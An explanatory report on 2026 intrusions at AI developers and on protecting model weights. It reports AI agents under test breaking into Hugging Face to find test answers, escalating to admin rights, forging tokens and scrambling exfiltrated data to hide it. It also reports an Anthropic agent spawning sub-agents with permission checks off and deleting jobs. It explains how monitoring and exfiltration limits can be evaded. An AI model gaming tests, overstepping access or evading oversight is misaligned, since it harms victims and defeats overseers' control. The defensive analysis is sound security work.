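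### Mistral's packages and the source code for sale

The TanStack attack also led to malicious versions of Mistral's packages. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) lists nine malicious releases across three npm packages and one of its Python library on PyPI. Mistral's investigation found that one developer's device was involved.

The npm releases were harmless by accident, because their start-up script referred to a file that did not exist. They were available from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 the next morning, according to GitLab. The Python release did work, but only on Linux, where it started collecting credentials when a program imported the library. Mac and Windows laptops were therefore unaffected, but GPU servers and build machines usually run Linux.

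TeamPCP then offered for sale what it said was Mistral's internal source code. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the offer covered about 5 gigabytes from 450 repositories, with code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. The group asked for up to $25,000 from a single buyer, invited Mistral to bid, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought it within a week.

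Mistral confirmed only part of this. In a statement to the news site BleepingComputer, which TechRadar quotes, it acknowledged that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system but said that the affected data did not belong to its core repositories. It did not confirm the number of repositories, the 5 gigabytes or the description of the contents.

That statement still discloses more than the company's advisory, which mentions the developer's device and reports "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". Both can be true if Mistral doesn't count the code system as global infrastructure, but a customer who read only the advisory would not have known that the attackers had reached the code system. Mistral AI's *Security advisories*, a list of notices, has no separate entry for stolen code. That absence is weak evidence against a theft, because the list is for events that may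 require customers to do something.

Mistral also said that the attackers had not compromised its research and testing environments. TeamPCP's claim could still be true. Hanna's training code sits in a repository that she can open from her laptop, so a thief could copy it without accessing the separate machines that run it.

Some news reports did not clearly separate what TeamPCP claimed from what had been confirmed. TechRadar reported the theft of 450 repositories as fact. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that no public evidence yet showed the files were authentic, and Apostol's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* also called the claims unverified. Neither TeamPCP nor Mistral is a neutral source, because TeamPCP was trying to sell the files and Mistral had a reputation to protect.

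The claimed five gigabytes, spread over 450 repositories, comes to about 11 megabytes each, which is believable for source code. At two bytes per weight, five gigabytes could hold at most 2.5 billion weights, so the files can't have included a full copy of a large model. If the claim is true, Mistral lost algorithmic insights. Copying five gigabytes takes about 40 seconds at one gigabit per second.

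### Hugging Face: from a dataset to several clusters

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face published a short account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a longer one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

No employee had to install or open anything. Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload, and a configuration file can tell them where to find the data. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of the two weaknesses that the agents used:

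1. HDF5, a format for scientific data, lets one file refer to data stored in another. The agents' dataset referred to files on the server that was processing it, and the server returned their contents as if they were ordinary data. This gave the agents the secrets and tokens in the server's environment variables, along with the source code of the program that processed datasets.
2. The configuration could also contain a template, a text with blanks for a program to fill in. The agents put instructions in one, and the server ran them as Python code.

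According to Elastic, the agents first tried to make the server fetch credentials from the cloud provider's internal service, but Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses blocked them. The list did not cover files on the server's own disk. As with Hydra, the dangerous file looked like a settings file.

Much of what happened next took under three hours on the evening of Saturday 11 July. The times below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company:

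- By 19:53 UTC the agents had started a privileged pod, which gave them root on its server, and they went on to run their software on eleven servers.
- At 21:23 they used a key they had found along the way to connect one of the servers to the company's private network. The next day they could reach 181 devices on that network. Reaching a device is not the same as logging in to it, so this was not a count of infected machines.
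- At 22:43 they used a stolen credential that gave them administrator rights on several clusters. It belonged to a shared service that had received those rights through a setup error.

The agents also took over a GitHub application that could change Hugging Face's source code and proposed a change to see how the build pipeline would respond. The company's review found no unauthorized changes to the code, and its published packages and container images matched the expected versions.

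Most of these steps relied on credentials and didn't need a new software flaw. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises defenders to watch the credentials and machine identities that "turn a foothold into a breach". Short-lived credentials gave less protection than usual because the agents could replace expired tokens. Once they had root on a server, they could use its identity to request new tokens. They also found the key that one of Hugging Face's systems used to sign tokens, so they could make valid ones themselves.

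The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. According to noze, several monitoring tools had produced warnings before then, but nobody had connected them or given them enough priority. Hugging Face says that an AI system that sorts its security alerts eventually connected them. The company then closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may start in its clusters. It also changed its alarms so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

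The agents took little compared with what they could reach. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to contain challenges and solutions from security tests for AI. They also read records of search queries and an internal database, which they did not alter. They probably took so little more because of what they were looking for than because of any barrier inside Hugging Face. An intruder who wanted to steal private models or plant a malicious checkpoint could have started with the same administrator rights and access to source code. It is unclear from the public accounts whether those rights would also have given access to customers' private models.

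### What "no evidence" depends on

Nearly everything known about these four cases comes from the victims. OpenAI hired an outside investigation firm both times, and Hugging Face also brought in specialists, but the companies wrote the public accounts themselves. The reliability of a claim that nobody entered a system depends on the company's logs, the records its systems keep of logins, downloads and connections. Investigators can find an intrusion in the logs only if the system recorded it, someone kept the record, and the record is readable.

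Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that an intruder copied a certain file, and then they find no trace of copying. If the logs would have recorded a copy nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would have recorded it only half the time, the chance falls to about 11%. If the company kept no logs for that system, the chance is still 20%, even though the company can truthfully say it found no evidence.

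The statements from OpenAI and Mistral don't give enough detail about the logs for an outsider to make this kind of estimate. In May, OpenAI wrote that it had "confirmed" that only credentials had left the affected repositories, but it wrote only that it had seen no evidence of harm to customer data or intellectual property. Malware on a laptop can also read code that the employee downloaded weeks earlier, and the repository server has no record of the malware reading it. In an earlier version of its advisory, which GitLab reproduces, Mistral reported "no indication" that anyone had compromised its infrastructure. In the final version, it reported "no impact". Mistral closed its investigation two days after it first published the advisory and did not explain what it had checked in between.

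Hugging Face published much more, and its account shows how easily investigators can miss evidence. Noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected, because the agents had scrambled their messages. The investigators found the rest only after working out the key. They also recovered logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, but few victims of a break-in can expect to get such logs.

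Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked analysis of the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face says the model let it do in hours what would usually take days.

According to noze, Hugging Face's network flow logs rule out bulk extraction. Such logs show which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not what the data was. If a cluster normally sends out 950 to 1,050 gigabytes a day, an extra 140 gigabytes, the size of a model with 70 billion weights, would push even a quiet day's total above that range. An extra 5 gigabytes of source code usually wouldn't, and a stolen key would be too small to notice. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, also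 distinguishes finding no bulk extraction in the logs from knowing that nothing left. The agents also sent some of their results out through Hugging Face's own public site, where they mixed with ordinary traffic.

These four cases aren't a fair sample of intrusions at AI developers either, so they can't show how often intruders reach training code or weights. In each case, the company needed the public to update an application, remove a package or replace a token. If an intruder only read internal training code, the company would have no such reason to disclose it and might not even know.

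### The four cases compared

The table lists only what the victims reported, except for entries marked as attackers' claims. The number of servers at Hugging Face comes from noze's summary.

| | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, May | Mistral, May | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A build job ran a malicious version of axios | TanStack malware on two employees' devices | The TanStack worm, involving one developer's device | A malicious dataset that a server processed automatically |
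| Credentials taken | Probably none, though the job had access to a signing certificate | Some credentials from code repositories; possibly signing certificates | Not listed, but the worm was able to publish packages | Cloud and cluster credentials, a token-signing key, network keys and write access to source code |
| Systems reached | One build job | Two devices and some code repositories | Mistral's published packages and a codebase management system; the attackers claim 450 repositories | Eleven servers, several clusters, the private network and source control |
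| What stopped it | The timing of the job, in OpenAI's view | OpenAI isolated the devices, ended sessions and replaced credentials | Removal of the packages within hours; Mistral hasn't explained how it secured the code system | The security team cut off network access |
| What the victim says was not reached | No evidence of access to user data or of harm to intellectual property | No evidence of harm to customer data, production systems or intellectual property | Core code repositories, hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments | Customer-facing models, packages and datasets, apart from five datasets |

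## What stands between a researcher's workstation and model weights

The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator rights on several clusters in one evening. An intruder ought to meet more barriers at a company that trains its own frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Suppose Hanna works at such a company, and her job is to fine-tune its one-trillion-weight model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A malicious package is now running on her laptop. The attacker could try to get the weights by using her live session, copying credentials to another computer, or changing code that a training job will run later.

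### Three routes from Hanna's laptop

Malware on a researcher's laptop can wait until she logs in to the cluster and then send its own commands over her connection. The commands come from her laptop and her account, after she has given her second factor. If she can copy a checkpoint, the malware can too, and the logs will record the copy under her name.

The surest defence is for Hanna to be unable to copy the weights. Her employer can let her run and fine-tune the model through a program that takes her examples and returns results, with no command for exporting the weights. If she occasionally needs the files themselves, a second person can approve the request, and the access can expire the same day. Malware could still submit a plausible request, or wait until a genuine one is approved and use the access alongside her. The approver therefore needs to know which file she wants and where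 it will go, and to approve only that.

An employer can try to keep malware from starting on an engineer's laptop by allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run. This would block a backdoor that arrives as a separate program, but ML engineers need Python, and Python can run almost any code, including malicious code in a package. The employer therefore also has to control which packages engineers can install.

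On the second route, the attacker copies Hanna's storage key or cluster login and uses it from his own computer. Besides using short-lived or device-bound credentials, the company can set its storage service to refuse all requests from outside its network, even those with a valid key. This doesn't stop an attacker who joins the private network, as the Hugging Face agents did with a key they had found, so the company also needs to limit which accounts and machines inside the network may read the weights.

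The third route works even if Hanna has no access to the weights. The malware edits a file in her copy of the training code, or uses her GitHub token to submit a change. Days later, a training job runs the altered code under the job's own identity. The job has to read and write checkpoints, so the attacker's code can too.

Code review by a second person is the main defence here, provided the scheduler blocks unreviewed code. Review is awkward in research because an engineer may change an experiment many times a day. A company could allow unreviewed code on small models and require review for any job that opens the frontier model's checkpoints. It can also cut training servers off from the internet so that altered code cannot send out what it reads.

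| Control | Live session | Stolen credentials | Altered job code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights on laptops | Removes the easiest copy | Removes the easiest copy | No effect |
| Short-lived or device-bound credentials | Little effect while the malware is running | Stops or shortens it | No effect |
| Tools that can't export weights | Stops it, if Hanna has no other access | Stops it, if her key doesn't open the storage directly | Stops it only if the job uses such tools too |
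| Second person approves raw access | Stops it unless the request fools the approver | Stops it in most cases | No effect, since the job already has access |
| Mandatory code review | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the reviewer notices |
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it |

Only the limit on outgoing data does something on every route, and it doesn't stop any of them by itself.

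### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out how much protection a company would need against different attackers. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They focused on weights because these are expensive to produce but cheap to use. They cite estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

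Several of the 38 attacks can begin on a machine like Hanna's. In one example, the breach of the password manager LastPass started on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in media software. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the measures relevant to a compromised workstation.

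| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that matter here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Second login factors, minimal permissions, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive actions, tracking of every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, very little outside code near the weights |
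| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into hardware, only approved applications, verified build records for all software |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when in production use |

For Hanna's employer, the important step is from level 2 to level 3. At level 2, the malware won't find the weights on her disk, but RAND doesn't count insiders among the attackers this level covers, and malware in Hanna's session has all the access of an insider. RAND notes that measures against dishonest employees also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as employees or take over their devices.

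A company can cut off an intruder who reaches a model through an interface, but not one who has copied the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. By the company's account, nobody took any weights.

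At Level 4, RAND no longer trusts software at the most critical points, so it puts the limit on outgoing data into hardware. An intruder with administrator rights can change a software setting, but a separate device that all outgoing data must pass through is much harder to change from inside the cluster.

RAND also had its experts score how feasible each attack was, from 1 to 5, for attackers of increasing ability. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company at level 1, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, even when several steps remain. A high score for stolen credentials, say, would mean that such thefts tend to help against a company with ordinary defences, not that a thief with Hanna's key could probably take a frontier model. Each score is also for a single operation, so a company that faces many attempts is at more risk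 than the score suggests.

The experts broadly agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Two of their disputes concern Hanna directly. Some thought that weights can't be safe unless access is cut to a few dozen people at most, and others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

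RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. It also warned that extra effort against one kind of attack can't make up for neglecting another. An attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server can avoid every control on the main one. Training produces many such copies, since each checkpoint contains the weights.

### What the companies say they do

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said that it protected model weights with more than 100 controls, including two-person authorisation, allowlisting on employees' devices and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. The controls were part of a standard it calls ASL-3, which is aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

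By August 2026 it had published a shorter, more specific list, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a 186-page document. The ten controls fit the first two routes well:

- Against misuse of a live session: two-person approval for access to weights, allowlisting, and a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts.
- Against stolen credentials: hardware security keys, authorisation of individual devices, restrictions on cloud storage locations, and a rule that rejects privileged operations from unapproved places.
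- Against both: limits on outgoing data, separated networks, and central monitoring for unusual behaviour.

Code review is the main defence on the third route, but it is not among the ten. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans, which it called non-binding, that required review of production code. Its policy page still reproduces them (Anthropic, 2026). The plans also included research tools without direct access to weights, scans of incoming packages, and fake weights as decoys. Anthropic said at the time that many of the planned measures were already in place. It is unclear whether the review requirement also covered researchers' experiments.

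Anthropic acknowledges that its protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown flaws, and says that no frontier developer is currently secure against them. Until May 2025, the exclusion of insiders applied only to highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The protections still cover a criminal who takes over Hanna's session, because Hanna isn't a dishonest insider, but they might not cover the same attack by a well-equipped intelligence service.

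Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further than its own protections. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company wants developers to guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and that it cites RAND's security level 4.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so a reader can't tell, for instance, whether the limits on outgoing data cover every cluster. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage must extend to spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which supply its cloud computers. The post raises a fair question, but its argument is based on the policy's wording and doesn't show that anyone could get in.

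In early 2026, someone from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking an internal Anthropic system that monitors AI models at work inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. However, this system does not control access to model weights.

An accident at Anthropic, also described on ai.rud.is, shows what monitoring can miss. An employee gave a coding agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the company was not logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. Malware that quietly read files through the same session would have been even harder to notice.

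OpenAI described similar weight controls in 2024. Access to storage for research models' weights required approval from more than one person, and its research network allowed outgoing connections only to listed addresses. Its statements on the two intrusions of 2026 describe added checks on the packages that employees' machines may install, but not how the weight controls have changed. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended a RAND level for each dangerous capability. It adopted only the general principles behind the levels, not RAND's lists of measures, so an outsider can't tell from the level alone which controls are in use.

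### How long the weights take to copy

The trillion weights of Hanna's model take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes per second. The last column shows what happens if the company limits all data leaving the cluster to 1 megabyte per second.

| What the intruder wants | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
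| A cloud key | A few kilobytes | Instant | Instant |
| Training code | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 17 minutes |
| A model with 70 billion weights | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 39 hours |
| A model with one trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 23 days |

A limit of this kind stretches an overnight theft to more than three weeks, giving the security team that long to notice. Anthropic says it hopes to lower its own limits until an intruder would find it very difficult to finish the transfer before being detected, even after compromising most of the company's systems.

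Three weeks is not always enough time to stop a theft. CircleCI closed its intruder's access 19 days after malware infected the engineer's laptop. In that time, at 1 megabyte per second, a thief could take about 1.6 terabytes, or four-fifths of Hanna's model. He could also shrink the weights first by storing each in half a byte, which cuts the file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer to six days, though the model will usually perform somewhat worse. The limit also has to apply to the whole cluster, because a hundred servers sending 1 megabyte per second each can send the full 2 terabytes in under six hours.

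How much such a limit interferes with normal work depends on what the servers are for. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, so 1 megabyte per second allows more than 160 of them each second. A popular product needs more, but its normal traffic is still small and regular compared with a copy of the weights. Research clusters are harder to limit because companies have good reasons to move whole checkpoints between data centres. Such a transfer looks just like a theft unless the company has approved the route and destination beforehand. The experts may have disagreed about these limits partly because they had different systems in mind.

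### The code and ideas already on the laptop

A limit on the cluster does little to protect code. Seventeen minutes is too short for most security teams to react, and the intruder may not need the cluster at all, because Hanna keeps a copy of the training code on her laptop, which has an ordinary internet connection.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to algorithmic insights and lists 44 ways of obtaining them. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't confine insights that way, because researchers' code is on developers' hard drives and in shared documents, findings circulate in messages, and people remember the most important ideas.

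These insights can save a thief a great deal of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who catches up on one year of progress needs roughly a third of the computing power for the same result. The rate is an average over a decade, and no thief gets every improvement at once, but the code and notes on a few researchers' laptops could plausibly contain several that a rival doesn't have.

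The experts in this study rated human routes as highly feasible for attackers of every ability, and the researchers warn about employees who reveal too much in conversation or at conferences. Malware on Hanna's laptop is thus only one of many possible leaks, but it can copy everything at once, including details she wouldn't remember or mention.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information among teams so that fewer people and machines have all of it. Hanna might download only the code for her own project and read colleagues' results in a system that logs what she opens. An intruder on her laptop would then get her project but not the whole repository. They also note that a company may choose different levels for the two assets, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. That may be reasonable, but one could then infer little about the security of the company's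 code from a claim that its "models" are safe at level 4.

### Broad access or separation

Researchers resist separation for good reasons. They find mistakes by looking at one another's code, and they often don't know in advance which result or checkpoint will matter. Stronger separation slows research, and at the top two levels, protecting insights could also mean isolated facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. The RAND researchers expect the conflict between security and research to be sharper for insights than for weights, because protecting ideas restricts ordinary conversation.

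Cutting the number of people with direct access to the weights greatly reduces the risk from infected workstations. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that malware infects 2% of workstations a year, and that infections are independent. If 500 people can copy the weights, the company should expect ten of their workstations to be infected each year. If 20 people can, the chance of at least one infection a year is still about one in three. Even a few dozen people are too many for this measure to be enough, so they also need a second person's approval.

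Approval works badly if people need it all the time. If 200 researchers each ask for the weights twice a day and each request takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them takes eight people all day. The approvers would start approving requests without checking them, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts. If good tools cover 95% of what researchers need, only 20 requests a day remain, which one person can review properly in a morning.

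This is why the copy-resistant interface seems to be the best way to resolve the conflict, at least for weights. RAND makes the same argument, since most uses don't require free access to the full set of weights. Hanna can fine-tune the model, measure its answers and compare versions without having a copy of the files. Some work can't be done through the interface, such as writing the code that loads the weights onto new hardware. A company can give the people who do that work dedicated machines on which nobody reads email, clones papers' repositories or installs packages from PyPI.

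No similar tool exists for ideas, so the realistic aim is to keep the most valuable projects in separate repositories and leave the rest open. Researchers then put up with separation only where it protects something important.

### The weights that did leak

No AI company has publicly reported that an intruder stole a frontier model's weights through an engineer's workstation. The two best-known leaks happened in other ways. RAND counts one as a clear case of a leading model being leaked and the other as an arguable case.

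In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it.

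Meta and Mistral had each already given copies of the weights to people outside the company, so neither controls on their own engineers' laptops nor limits on data leaving their clusters would have prevented the leaks. Providing access only through an interface would have prevented both, but outside researchers could not then have studied Meta's models as freely, and Mistral's customer could not have run the model on its own computers.

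The lack of a known workstation case offers only limited reassurance. Both leaks became known because somebody published the files. A government or competitor that stole weights for private use would have no reason to publish them, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.
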